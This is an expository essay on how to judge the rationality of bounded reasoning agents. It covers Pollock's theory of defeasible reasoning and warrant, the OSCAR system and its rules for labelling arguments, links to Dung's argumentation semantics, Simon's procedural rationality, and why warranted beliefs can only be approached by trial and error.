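# Procedural and limit-based standards of rationality for bounded artificial agents

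## What is being judged when a bounded agent is called rational

A bounded agent has finite time, memory and computing speed, so it must often act before its reasoning is complete. Every person is a bounded agent, and so is every computer program that chooses what to do. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long disagreed about what makes such an agent rational, partly because they are judging different things. Some judge the reasoning the agent has carried out. Others judge the conclusions that reasoning would settle on if it could continue forever, and still others judge how well the agent does by the time it has to act.

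Even a modest set of beliefs can be too large to check for consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which someone wants to check whether 140 logically independent beliefs are consistent. The check covers about 1.4 × 10^42 items and would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The article describes these items as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The figure is 2^140, the number of ways of marking each belief true or false.) So nobody can be sure of meeting even the seemingly minimal demand that a rational agent keep its beliefs consistent. One response is to keep the demand as an ideal and grade real agents by how close they come to meeting it, and the other is to change the demand.

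### A question about swans

A program that maintains a guide to birds might have to print a verdict at noon on the sentence "all swans are white": yes, no, or no opinion. All the evidence it will have is already in its memory. It has a record of many swans, all of them white, a note that an ornithologist says not all swans are white, and another note that a colleague, whom the program has good grounds to trust, calls the ornithologist incompetent. Apart from the program and its deadline, the example comes from *Defeasible Reasoning* by John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona who also built automated reasoners.

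The program generalises from the swan records, so its answer is yes. The records give it a defeasible reason, meaning one that supports a conclusion but can lose its force when further considerations come in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such reasoning as rationally compelling but not deductively valid, because the premises can all be true and the conclusion false. Pollock's test is whether you can give up the conclusion and still keep every premise. If a black swan turns up, you have to give up the conclusion, but you can keep the premises because the white swans on record are still white. With a deductive argument, giving up the conclusion means giving up a premise too.

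Next the program processes the ornithologist's testimony. This is a rebutting defeater, meaning a consideration that defeats a defeasible reason by supporting the opposite conclusion. If the two reasons are equally strong, the program's answer becomes "no opinion". Pollock holds that an agent in this position should withhold belief, much as you should if you were in a windowless room and two equally reliable people came in, one reporting rain and the other denying it.

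Then it gets to the colleague's remark, which breaks the link between "the ornithologist says so" and "it is so" and is therefore an undercutting defeater. The remark is no evidence that swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist might still be right by accident. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) gives a simpler example. Something looks red to you, and you learn that red lights are shining on it and can make things look red when they aren't. You lose your reason for thinking it red without gaining a reason to think it some other colour. In the swan case, the remark removes the testimony as a reason, so nothing opposes the generalisation and the answer goes back to yes.

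A stage of reasoning is the state of an agent's reasoning after finitely many steps, including the arguments built so far. Over three stages, the program answered "yes", "no opinion" and "yes" again without receiving new information. Pollock calls reasoning synchronically defeasible when new information can overturn its conclusions, and diachronically defeasible when more reasoning about the same information can. Diachronic defeasibility is a particular problem for bounded agents, because an agent with unlimited speed would see all the arguments at once and never have to change its mind without new evidence.

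Suppose for simplicity that the memory yields only these three arguments, and that noon can arrive at different points in the program's reasoning. An assessor could score the steps the program took, the answer it gave at noon, or the answer it would have settled on with unlimited further reasoning. The sentence is false, since there are black swans in Australia.

| What the program does before noon | Steps taken | Answer at noon | Answer with unlimited reasoning |
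|---|---|---|---|
| Generalises from the swan records | sound so far | yes (false) | yes |
| Also weighs the ornithologist's testimony | sound so far | no opinion | yes |
| Skips the records and guesses | none | no (true) | yes |

The program that only generalised made no bad inference, and its answer is the one it would have kept, yet its guide misinforms readers. The program that also weighed the testimony did more good reasoning, which took it further from the answer it would have settled on and left its readers better off. The guesser got the best result, but without good reasoning, and its answer contradicts what it would have concluded from its own records. The programs therefore rank differently depending on whether we judge their reasoning, how close they came to the answers they would have settled on, or their results.

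The table is open to dispute. Someone who grades steps might mark down the program that stopped at the swan records, because choosing what to think about next is also a step, and the program should have looked at the unread testimony in its memory before stopping. Someone who grades results wouldn't be impressed by one lucky guess and would want to know how the guessing program does over thousands of questions, where it presumably does badly.

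### When an answer has settled

An agent's answers to a question converge if, after some stage, they never change. If a(n) is the answer at stage n, then the answers converge to a when there is some number N such that a(n) = a for every n ≥ N. For the swan program, N is 3, because the answer was yes at stage 1 but changed at stage 2 before settling.

The definition requires only that some such N exist, and N can be arbitrarily large. An answer that flips back and forth forever does not converge. Convergence is also defined for each question separately, so if an agent faces infinitely many questions, each answer may eventually settle even if there is no stage by which all of them have settled.

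Most importantly, the agent may be unable to tell when it has reached N. A second program might have the same three records plus a fourth, which says that the colleague has been feuding with the ornithologist for years and disparages him to everyone. After three arguments, both programs have built the same reasoning and give the same answer. The first program is finished, but the second has yet to build an argument that undercuts the colleague's remark, reinstates the ornithologist's testimony and returns the answer to "no opinion". Nothing in the first three arguments shows which situation a program is in.

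A program with four records in memory could check whether it had used them all. But Pollock claims that any sophisticated reasoner will never finish reasoning. Even an agent that did only deductive logic would always have more inferences to draw, and a later one could be a defeater for something the agent had long accepted.

The same gap appears in the study of scientific inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* discusses an inquirer who has seen only black ravens and boldly generalises that all ravens are black. This bold method will eventually settle on the right answer, but neither the method nor anyone using it may ever be certain that it has done so. William James put this as "no bell tolls". The raven-watcher is waiting for new observations, while the swan program has all its information from the start and is waiting only for its own arguments, but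 neither gets a signal that it has settled on the right answer. A sceptic who refuses to generalise until he is certain will never answer the question if all the ravens he sees are in fact black.

### Simon's two kinds of rationality

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Herbert Simon drew the best-known distinction in this area, arguing that economists and psychologists had been using the word "rationality" for two different things. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" within the conditions and constraints the actor faces. His example is the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements. Given that goal and the prices and contents of the available foods, there is one right solution, whoever is solving the problem. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate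 deliberation". In the diet example, this depends on the method used to find the diet.

The same behavior can be substantively irrational but procedurally reasonable. Simon describes experiments in which people try to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X's and 30% O's. Always predicting X would be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. People act as if the sequence had a pattern and try to extrapolate it, so they guess X about 70% of the time and are right in only 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). This is plainly a substantive failure but less clearly a procedural one, at least at first, because looking for a pattern is reasonable if you don't yet know that there isn't one.

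Simon thought that procedural rationality mattered most for problems that take a lot of computation. In the travelling-salesman problem, for example, one looks for the best route through a number of cities. The number of routes is finite, so in principle one can list them all and pick the best, but it grows so fast that no computer will finish the list for any sizeable problem. Simon saw no point in prescribing the best solution when nobody has a procedure for finding it with an acceptable amount of computing. A theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions. His model is expert chess players, who seldom look at as many as 100 branches before moving, rely on a large stock of remembered patterns, and stop when they find a move that is good enough.

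Under a limit standard, an agent is judged by the conclusions its reasoning would settle on if it continued without end. Neither of Simon's notions is a limit standard. Substantive rationality is the easier one to mistake for it, because under both the benchmark may be an answer the agent never reaches. For the travelling salesman the two coincide, since unlimited computing would find the best route. But Simon also discusses a model by the economist John Muth in which a producer has to forecast a price that random shocks will then disturb. The substantively rational output is the one that suits the actual price, and no amount of thinking will find it, because the shocks are unpredictable. A producer who reasoned forever would end up with an excellent forecast and, most of the time, the wrong output. Similarly, the swan program settles on yes when the true answer is no. Under a limit standard,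 the agent is judged only by what its own premises and reasons support.

Procedural rationality falls short of a limit standard for a different reason. It concerns the deliberation that took place and leaves open where more of it would have led. A chess player who stops at a good-enough move may have deliberated well, even if another hour would have changed the choice. Simon doesn't make the further claim that might link the two standards, that deliberation is "appropriate" when it tends towards the answer it would finally settle on. He is concerned with computing effort and acceptable solutions. He grants that one can assign a penalty to computation and then calculate the best moment to stop, which makes the problem look like optimisation again, but in his view the task has still changed into one of devising workable procedures.

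### Two meanings of "warrant"

Pollock calls a proposition warranted for an agent if an argument for it is undefeated among all the arguments the agent could build from its premises and reasons. In 1994 he described warrant as "justification in the limit".

Alvin Plantinga was using the word "warrant" for something else at the same time. In the *Preface* to *Warrant and Proper Function*, Plantinga (1992) defines warrant as whatever turns true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. On his own theory, a belief has warrant when properly functioning faculties produce it in an environment that suits them, according to a design plan successfully aimed at truth.

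A case that Plantinga takes from Pollock in *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism* shows how much their notions of warrant differ. You look at a red ball and believe that it is red. Without your knowing it, the ball is lit by red light, which would have made it look red even if it were white. Your belief is true and justified, but both philosophers would deny that you know it, so it doesn't have enough warrant in Plantinga's sense. But if nothing you have seen or remember bears on the lighting, you could reason forever without finding a defeater, so the belief is warranted in Pollock's sense. The two notions also apply to different things, since Plantinga's is a property of beliefs somebody holds, whereas a proposition can be warranted in Pollock's sense before the agent has thought of it.

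Plantinga argues with Pollock chiefly over justification and knowledge. He objects that someone could faithfully follow their own rules of reasoning when those rules are bad, and that the resulting beliefs would fall far short of knowledge. This is a serious objection to a theory of knowledge, but it doesn't address whether an agent with a deadline should care what it would conclude if it could reason indefinitely.

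### Three positions

There are three main positions on this question. Defenders of a procedural standard hold that an agent is rational if the reasoning it has actually carried out was good, even if more reasoning would have led it to a different conclusion. Defenders of a limit standard hold that an agent's beliefs should be judged against the conclusions its reasoning would eventually settle on, so a good reasoner is one whose beliefs reach those conclusions and stay there. Others judge an agent by how well it does in the time it has. In the version known as bounded optimality, this means that no other program on the same machine would do better in the same environments.

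Pollock doesn't fit neatly into any one of these groups. He calls the set of warranted propositions the target of defeasible reasoning, which sounds like a limit standard. But he also says that an agent has to act on what it currently believes, and that it need not have been irrational if it would have acted differently with more time to think.

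## Pollock's account of justified and warranted belief

Pollock wanted a theory of rational belief precise enough to run on a computer, and he wrote a program called OSCAR to run it. The theory's central rules take all the arguments an agent has built so far and return the conclusions it should believe. A conclusion is warranted if the same rules would return it given all the arguments the agent could ever build. The meaning of "warranted" therefore depends on how the rules handle conflicting arguments, and any oddity in the rules also affects what is warranted.

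### The inference graph

A robot sees an object that looks red and infers that it is red (argument A). Its memory holds a log entry recording that the lamp in the room is red, from which it can infer that the lamp is red now (argument B). Things can look red under a red lamp when they aren't, so B undercuts A. The memory also holds a later note that someone has replaced the lamp. If so, the log entry is no guide to the present lamp. This argument, C, undercuts B but leaves open what colour the new lamp is. The robot has all three pieces of information in memory before it starts to reason.

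Pollock represents this kind of reasoning as an inference graph, whose nodes are premises and steps of inference. Inference links connect each conclusion to the nodes from which the agent drew it, and defeat links run from each defeater to the step it defeats. If the agent reaches the same conclusion by two arguments, the conclusion gets two nodes, so that one can be defeated without the other. The robot's full graph has six nodes, which are three premises and the conclusion the robot draws from each. One defeat link runs from B to A and another from C to B.

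The next job is to label the nodes "defeated" or "undefeated". Pollock defines a partial status assignment as a labelling of some or all of the nodes that obeys these rules:

1. Premises that have no defeaters get the label "undefeated".
2. A node gets "undefeated" exactly when every node from which the agent directly inferred it has the label "undefeated" and every node that defeats it has the label "defeated".
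3. A node gets "defeated" exactly when at least one node from which the agent directly inferred it has the label "defeated", or at least one node that defeats it has the label "undefeated".

A status assignment is a maximal labelling that obeys the rules, meaning that no larger labelling that obeys them contains it. Some graphs have several status assignments. A node counts as undefeated if every status assignment labels it "undefeated", and as defeated otherwise.

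A conclusion is justified at a stage of reasoning, as Pollock, in *The Theoretical Basis*, defines it, if some undefeated argument supports it at that stage. The robot's graph has just one status assignment at each stage:

| Arguments built so far | A: the object is red | B: the lamp is red | C: the log entry is out of date | Justified in believing the object is red? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | undefeated | not built | not built | yes |
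| A and B | defeated | undefeated | not built | no |
| A, B and C | undefeated | defeated | undefeated | yes |

In the last row, C is undefeated because nothing defeats it. C therefore defeats B, and since only B could defeat A, A is undefeated again.

Nothing the robot saw or remembered changed between the rows, so its conclusions changed through reasoning alone, as the swan program's did. New information could overturn them too. Pollock (2007), in *OSCAR*, calls reasoning that is open to both kinds of change "doubly defeasible", and complains that most of the literature dealt only with new information. OSCAR allows for both by separating two steps. It builds arguments without checking whether anything defeats them, then computes their labels. When it builds more arguments, it recomputes the labels.

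Whether the robot's belief is ever interrupted depends on the order in which it builds the three arguments. In four of the six possible orders, it is justified in believing that the object is red from the moment it builds A. Only if it builds C last is there a stage at which it has built A but shouldn't believe the conclusion. Once it has built all three arguments, the labels are the same whatever the order was.

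Computing the labels can be demanding for a bounded agent. Each node can be defeated, undefeated or unlabelled, so a graph with n nodes has 3^n candidate labellings, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 nodes. (Pollock gives the number as 2^(n+1) − 1, which is too low for any graph with more than one node.) OSCAR avoids searching through all the labellings by first filling in every label that the rules force, then trying alternatives only where the rules leave a choice.

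### When arguments tie

Suppose the log entry and the note are gone, and the robot instead has reports from two equally reliable technicians. One reports that the lamp is red and the other that it is white. These conclusions rebut each other, and the graph now has two status assignments:

| | The lamp is red | The lamp is white | The object is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | undefeated | defeated | defeated |
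| Second assignment | defeated | undefeated | undefeated |

None of the three conclusions is undefeated in both assignments, so the robot shouldn't believe any of them. Pollock calls this collective defeat. The conclusion that the lamp is red is undefeated in one assignment but not in the other, so Pollock calls it provisionally defeated. It can still defeat other conclusions, and here it stops the robot from believing that the object is red. In the original case, once the robot had built C, the only status assignment labelled B "defeated", so B could not defeat A.

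Some researchers in artificial intelligence have defended "credulous" reasoners, which settle a tie by picking a side at random, because an agent has to do something. Pollock thinks this confuses deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. If two picnic sites seem equally good, you should choose one at random, since either is better than no picnic. But if a doctor's evidence is evenly split between two diseases, choosing at random could be disastrous, because the wrong treatment might do great harm when both diseases would have been mild if left untreated. A doctor who settled the tie by believing one diagnosis couldn't tell that this case differs from the picnic. So Pollock wants an agent's beliefs to record the tie, and a separate decision system to work out what to do about it. This seems right, but it means that the decision system needs the probability of each side of the tie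 as well as a list of justified beliefs.

In the lottery paradox, a fair lottery has a million tickets, exactly one of which will win. You have an excellent reason to believe of each ticket that it will lose. But if the other 999,999 tickets lose, this one wins, so your arguments about the others combine into a rebutting defeater. The graph has a million status assignments, and in each of them the conclusion about a different ticket is defeated while the rest are undefeated. No conclusion is undefeated in all of them, so under Pollock's rules you shouldn't believe of any ticket that it will lose, although you can believe that it is very unlikely to win.

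The philosopher Henry Kyburg and others disagree. They think it is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose. Pollock replies that if you were justified in believing this outright, it would be irrational to buy the ticket whatever the prize. But if a ticket costs a dollar and the prize is a billion dollars, you should obviously buy it. Further reasoning doesn't break the tie either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project* quotes the version of the principle in Pollock's 1995 book *Cognitive Carpentry*. That version is about warrant, and it implies that the conclusions about the tickets aren't warranted.

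An argument with the same structure as the lottery argument could undermine the robot's trust in its camera. Suppose its colour judgments are right 99.9% of the time. Out of 10,000 independent judgments, the chance that at least one is wrong is more than 99.99%, so the robot has a strong reason to believe that they include a mistake. For any one judgment, if the other 9,999 are right, that one must be wrong. If this argument worked, no colour judgment would be justified.

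Pollock answers that the two cases differ in what follows from learning about the other tickets or judgments. If you learn that every other ticket has lost, you can be sure that yours has won, but if the robot learns that all its other colour judgments were right, it has no more reason than before to doubt this one. On his analysis, the assumption that the others are right undercuts the statistical argument that there is a mistake somewhere, so the individual judgments are not defeated.

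On Pollock's account, the robot is also justified in believing the conjunction of its 10,000 judgments, even though by its own statistics the chance that they are all right is below 0.01%. Pollock accepts the same kind of result for the author of a long book, who he thinks can be justified in believing that everything in it is true, even though such books usually contain some falsehoods. He argues that the statistic about such books no longer applies to a particular book once each of its claims is warranted. This is hard to accept, because a robot that staked anything valuable on having made no mistakes in 10,000 judgments would be making a terrible bet.

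### How the rules changed

Pollock's first published rules, from 1987, worked differently. Prakken and Horty describe them and the later versions in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. Under the 1987 rules, an argument is "in" or "out" at each of a series of levels. An argument with a step that defeats another of its own steps is out at every level. Any other argument is in at level 0, and is in at each later level if no argument that was in at the previous level defeats it. An argument is ultimately undefeated if it is in at every level from some point on.

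For the robot, A, B and C are all in at level 0. At level 1 only C is in, because B was in at level 0 and defeats A, while C defeats B. At level 2, A is in again, since B was out at level 1. Nothing changes after that, so A and C are ultimately undefeated, which agrees with the later rules. The technicians' conclusions are both in at every even level and both out at every odd level, so neither is ultimately undefeated. The levels are rounds of a calculation on a fixed set of arguments, not stages of reasoning, because the robot builds no new arguments between them. But the test for the result is again whether a sequence of answers settles.

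Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, developed a more abstract theory in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). The theory represents only which arguments defeat which and leaves out what they are about. According to Prakken and Horty, Dung also proved that if no argument defeats itself, Pollock's 1987 rules pick out exactly the same arguments as what Dung calls the grounded semantics.

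The proof depends on looking at the levels two at a time. Let U(S) be the set of arguments that no argument in S defeats. Going up one level means applying U once. Applying it twice gives Dung's characteristic function, F(S) = U(U(S)). An argument belongs to F(S) if, for each of its defeaters, some argument in S defeats that defeater. In other words, S can defend it. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, and in a finite case you can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing changes:

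- F(∅) = {C}, because only C has no defeaters.
- F({C}) = {A, C}, because C defends A against B.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the calculation stops.

In the example of the two technicians, F(∅) is empty because all three conclusions have defeaters, so the calculation ends with the empty set. Dung wanted a general theory of acceptable arguments, while Pollock wanted to say what a thinker should believe, so their arriving at the same set is some evidence that Pollock's levels weren't just a quirk of his notation.

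Hadassa Jakobovits proved that the rules with status assignments, which Pollock published in 1994 and 1995, are equivalent to Dung's preferred semantics, which selects sets of acceptable arguments that are as large as possible. These rules and the 1987 rules can give different results even when no argument defeats itself. Suppose the robot has its log entry about the red lamp and notes from two inspectors, each claiming that the log and the other inspector are unreliable. Under the 1987 rules, every conclusion flips between in and out forever, so the robot isn't justified in believing that the object is red. Under the later rules, there are two status assignments, one for each inspector who might be right. The log is defeated in both, which leaves the conclusion that the object is red undefeated, so the robot is justified in believing it.

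Pollock holds that a conclusion is undefeated only if at least one particular argument for it is undefeated in every assignment. The conclusion that the log is unreliable fails this test because it rests on a different inspector's word in each of the two assignments. So, oddly, the robot may disregard the log without being justified in believing that it is unreliable.

Pollock himself changed the rules mainly because of arguments that defeat themselves. Prakken and Horty give the example of a witness, John, who says that he isn't credible. If you infer from this that he isn't credible, you lose your reason for believing anything he says, including that he isn't credible. Under the 1987 rules, the argument that ends by undercutting John's testimony is out at every level, so it can't defeat anything. You are then justified in believing both that John isn't credible and whatever else he tells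 you, such as that the suspect hit the victim.

The later rules give a clearly better result. Under them, the conclusion that John isn't credible can be labelled neither "undefeated" nor "defeated". If it is undefeated, it leads to its own defeat, and if it is defeated, nothing is left to defeat it. The only status assignment therefore leaves it unlabelled. A conclusion counts as undefeated only if every assignment labels it "undefeated", so this one counts as defeated, and so does the rest of John's testimony.

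But these rules treat similar cases differently when people accuse one another of being unreliable. Suppose Albert says that the suspect hit the victim and Donald says that he didn't. If Albert and Bob each call the other unreliable, then under these rules you should believe neither Albert nor Donald about the suspect. If instead Albert calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carole unreliable and Carole calls Albert unreliable, the rules can't label any of the three accusations. Albert's testimony about the suspect then can't be labelled "undefeated", but Donald's can, so you should believe Donald. Whether you should believe Donald therefore depends on whether the ring of accusers has an even or an odd number of people. Pollock found this unacceptable and revised his rules again in 2009. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon has defended the difference, arguing that an even ring is a dilemma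 and an odd one a paradox.

Pollock was also unsure what to do about reasons of unequal strength. In his 1995 version, a defeater weaker than its target has no effect, while from 2002 he explored the idea that it should weaken the target. If the robot's log is slightly less reliable than its colour vision, the log entry makes no difference under the 1995 version but should lower the robot's confidence under the later one. In his survey of defeasible reasoning, Pollock wrote that the 1995 treatment of strength was wrong and that the 2002 version, or something close to it, might be right.

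### From justified to warranted

All these rules apply to whatever graph the agent has built so far. Warrant depends instead on what Pollock calls the "idealized inference graph", which contains every argument the agent could build. A proposition is warranted if it has an undefeated node in that graph. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Pollock's System* uses "warranted" for a belief's status in the graph that represents the agent's present cognitive state, which Pollock calls "justified".)

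If the robot's memory yields only A, B and C, the idealised graph is the one it has at the third stage. The proposition that the object is red is therefore warranted at all three stages, and was warranted before the robot began to reason. At the second stage, however, the robot is not justified in believing this proposition. It is justified in believing that the lamp is red, although that proposition is not warranted. As in the swan example, a warranted proposition can still be false, for instance if the replacement lamp is also red and the object is white.

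If there are only finitely many arguments and the agent eventually builds them all, its graph becomes the idealised graph. The warranted beliefs are then the ones on which its reasoning settles, as Pollock's phrase "justification in the limit" suggests. This can fail when there are infinitely many arguments. For example, a log with no last entry might record in entry 1 that the object is red, in entry 2 that entry 1 is unreliable, in entry 3 that entry 2 is unreliable, and so on. The idealised graph then has two status assignments. In one, the odd-numbered entries are undefeated and the even-numbered ones are defeated, and in the other it is the reverse. Since entry 1 is undefeated in only one of them, the belief that the object is red isn't warranted.

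The robot's beliefs along the way depend on the order in which it reads the entries. If it reads them in sequence, its answer changes at every step. Suppose it instead reads them in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, and so on. Whenever it reaches an even-numbered entry, it has already read the entry that discredits it. It is then justified at every stage in believing that the object is red, even though this belief is never warranted.

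No real robot has an infinite log, but a finite set of premises can support infinitely many arguments, so finite memory doesn't rule such cases out. A limit standard could therefore judge an agent either by what the idealised graph supports or by the beliefs the agent actually settles on. Warrant, as defined here, depends on what the graph supports. Pollock's i.d.e.-adequacy requires the agent's beliefs to settle on the warranted answer to every question that interests it.

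The robot's second stage provides the best case for treating warrant as the target of reasoning. Having built A and B, the robot believes that the lamp is red, and the belief is justified because the robot has handled its arguments correctly. Yet it ought to give the belief up as soon as it thinks about the note, which was in its memory all along. Usually, new evidence explains why someone ought to give up a justified belief, but here there is none. If being justified at a stage were the only standard, we could say that the robot was right to hold the belief then and is right to drop it now, but we couldn't say what was wrong with the belief. If we also use warrant as a standard, we can say that the robot's information, all things considered, never supported the belief. Pollock accordingly describes the warranted propositions as the "ultimately reasonable" conclusions that a defeasible reasoner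 is trying to identify.

The robot considered more arguments at the second stage than at the first, and as a result it gave up a warranted belief about the object and adopted an unwarranted one about the lamp. Someone who prefers a procedural standard could say that the robot's view after the second stage is better simply because it takes more into account, but by that measure the second stage was also an improvement on the first. To count the second stage as a temporary move away from warranted belief, we need a standard based on where the arguments eventually lead. Such a standard also gives an agent a reason to keep thinking when all its present beliefs are justified, since any of them could turn out to be unwarranted, like the belief about the lamp.

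## Why warranted beliefs cannot be listed, only approached

No program can list all and only the warranted beliefs of an agent that reasons defeasibly with a reasonably rich logic. Such a program would make aiming at warrant easy, because the agent could believe everything on the list and never have to retract anything. Instead, the agent can sometimes use a procedure that gives an answer straight away and may later change it.

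### What a program can list

A set is recursively enumerable if some program, given endless time, would print every member of it and nothing else. A set is decidable if some program can determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given candidate belongs to it. Decidability is the stronger property, because a program that only prints members lets you confirm that an item is in the set once it appears, but never lets you rule out an item just because it hasn't appeared yet.

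First-order logic is the logic of "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not", and its theorems are the formulas provable without premises. "If there is someone whom everyone admires, then everyone admires someone" is a theorem. Its converse is not, since two people might each admire only themselves. The theorems are recursively enumerable, which means that a program can list them. The program generates every string of symbols in order of length, checks whether each is a correct proof, and prints the last line of those that are. Every theorem has a finite proof, so the program eventually prints it.

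In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no program can decide, for every formula, whether it is a theorem. It follows that no program can list all the non-theorems. If one could, you could run it alongside the program that lists all the theorems and wait for your formula to appear on one of the lists. Every formula would eventually appear, so the two programs together would decide whether any formula is a theorem, which Church proved impossible.

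Searching for counterexamples, like the two people who admire only themselves, won't find every non-theorem. A program can search every finite group of people, but some non-theorems are true in all of them. One is "if everyone admires someone, and everyone admires whoever their heroes admire, then someone admires themselves". In a finite group, if you keep moving from a person to one of their heroes, you eventually return to someone you have already met, and by the second condition that person admires themselves. The sentence is false only in some infinite groups, such as one with a person for each whole number, each admiring everyone with a higher number.

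### The proof

Suppose an agent can do first-order logic and has a defeasible rule that lets it conclude, for any formula F, that F has no proof. Suppose too that it has no other reasons that bear on such conclusions. If the agent proves F, the proof defeats the conclusion that F has no proof. Nothing can defeat the proof, because it is deductive and has no premises to give up.

The conclusion "F has no proof" is warranted exactly when F is not a theorem. If F is a theorem, one of the arguments the agent could build is a proof of F, which rules out the conclusion. Otherwise, no such argument exists.

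No program can list all of the agent's warranted conclusions. If one could, deleting everything except conclusions of the form "F has no proof" would leave a list of the non-theorems, which no program can produce. The agent needs only one defeasible rule and the ordinary rules of logic for this to hold, so the result doesn't depend on infinite memory.

Pollock credits David Israel and Raymond Reiter with noticing informally, in 1980, that the set of warranted conclusions need not be recursively enumerable. He gave a more formal proof in *How to reason defeasibly* (1992).

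An agent can't check for defeaters before it draws a conclusion. Pollock points out that if there is no general way to tell whether an argument for a given conclusion exists, there is no general way to tell whether an argument for a defeater exists. An agent that waited to rule out every defeater would often wait forever. An agent also adopts a plan on the assumption that nothing will wreck it, but its search for things that might wreck it may never end, so Pollock concludes that no program can list every planning problem together with its solutions.

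One possible solution is to give the agent a weaker logic. Pollock says that most implemented defeasible reasoners work only with decidable logics such as the propositional calculus, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no "every" or "some". He thinks this is too weak for a generally intelligent agent, whose knowledge might include any part of science or mathematics, though a warehouse robot may not need set theory. But even with a decidable logic, a bounded agent with a deadline may still have to act before it has ruled out defeat. Checking a propositional formula with 100 basic sentences by truth table requires 2^100 rows, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion rows a second. Other methods are often much faster, but none is known to be fast in every case.

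### Approaching the warranted beliefs

Let A(n) be the set of conclusions that an agent is justified in believing at stage n. If the agent reasons only deductively, A(n) can grow but never shrink, and it eventually includes everything that follows from the agent's premises. Pollock calls this approximating a set from below. If the agent reasons defeasibly, A(n) can also lose members, and at any stage it may contain unwarranted conclusions and lack warranted ones. Pollock compares the changing set to a wobbling soap bubble, which bulges beyond its final shape in some places and falls short of it in others until it settles.

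He turned this picture into a requirement on reasoners, which he called i.d.e.-adequacy. For every proposition p in which the reasoner is interested:

1. If p is warranted, then from some stage on the reasoner is always justified in believing it.
2. If p is not warranted, then from some stage on the reasoner is never justified in believing it.

A reasoner could satisfy the first clause alone by accepting everything, or the second alone by accepting nothing. One that satisfies both produces what Pollock calls a "defeasible enumeration" of the warranted propositions that interest it. In simple cases it may finish, but in complicated ones it reasons forever.

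The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the mathematician E. Mark Gold had already studied this kind of computation in separate papers published in 1965. A trial-and-error procedure answers a yes-or-no question and may change its answer, but only finitely many times. The last answer counts as the result, though no signal marks it as the last.

Putnam and Gold also worked out which sets such a procedure can handle. Write a(p, n) = 1 if the procedure's answer at stage n is that p belongs to the set, and 0 if its answer is that p doesn't. If the answers always converge to the truth, there are two equivalent ways to define membership:

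- p belongs if there is an N such that a(p, n) = 1 for every n ≥ N.
- p belongs if for every N there is an n ≥ N such that a(p, n) = 1.

The first definition requires the answer to be "yes" from some stage on, while the second requires only that "yes" keep recurring. They give different results only if an answer never stops changing. Logicians call a set Δ2 if it can be defined in both forms ("there is an N such that for every n" and "for every N there is an n"), each ending in a condition that a program can check. Every set with a trial-and-error procedure is therefore Δ2, and Putnam and Gold showed the converse. Pollock holds that the set of warranted conclusions is Δ2.

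### How often the answer can change

When asked whether F has no proof, the procedure first answers "yes", then checks possible proofs in order of length. If it finds a proof of F, it switches to "no" and never changes its answer again, so it retracts at most once. For the theorem about the person whom everyone admires, it soon finds a proof and retracts. The converse has no proof, so the procedure searches forever and keeps its first answer.

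After a retraction, the agent knows that its answer is final. Before one, it generally doesn't, and no redesign would let it compute in every case how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for each formula F, a number b(F) such that if F is a theorem, the search finds a proof within b(F) steps. Running the search for b(F) steps would then show whether F is a theorem, which would contradict Church's result. So whatever waiting times a program computes, the search will take longer for some theorems.

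Nested defeaters can make the agent change its answer more often. Suppose a colleague vouches for a piece of software, which gives the agent a defeasible reason to believe the software works. A proof of formula F would show that the colleague had misread the specification, which would undercut his testimony. A proof of formula G would show that the passage he misread doesn't apply to this software, which would defeat the defeater.

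| Proofs the agent has found | Justified in believing that the software works? |
|---|---|
| neither | yes |
| F only | no |
| F and G | yes |
| G only | yes |

The belief is warranted unless F is a theorem and G is not. If the agent proves F and then G, it drops the belief and later readopts it, but if it proves G first, it keeps the belief throughout.

In the simpler case, a program could list the unwarranted conclusions, because they correspond to the theorems. The second layer makes that impossible too. Suppose there are many such beliefs, each with its own F and G. Among those whose F is a well-known theorem, the unwarranted ones are those whose G is not a theorem, and no program can list them all. Among those whose G is plainly not a theorem, the warranted ones are those whose F is not a theorem, and no program can list them all either. Trial and error still reaches the right answer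 for each belief, changing its answer at most twice.

With k defeaters in a chain, each directed at the one before, the answer can change at most k times. The answer is "yes" if the agent has found an even number of defeaters in an unbroken run starting from the first, and "no" if the number is odd. That number can only grow. An agent that knows k therefore knows that a k-th change would be the last, but an agent with no bound on the chain's length can't know this about any change.

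### What Pollock's proof assumes

Pollock proved that a reasoner with OSCAR's structure is i.d.e.-adequate under what he calls "reasonable assumptions" about the structure of the defeasible reasons it is given and the adequacy of its "monotonic reasoner". The monotonic reasoner is the part that builds arguments without regard to whether they are defeated.

The argument-builder has to be adequate for the agent to be i.d.e.-adequate. If it considered only proofs of up to 1,000 lines, and F were a theorem whose shortest proof was longer than that, the agent would believe forever that F has no proof. This would violate the second clause of i.d.e.-adequacy. If the argument-builder missed a defeater of a defeater, the agent could permanently reject a warranted proposition, which would violate the first clause.

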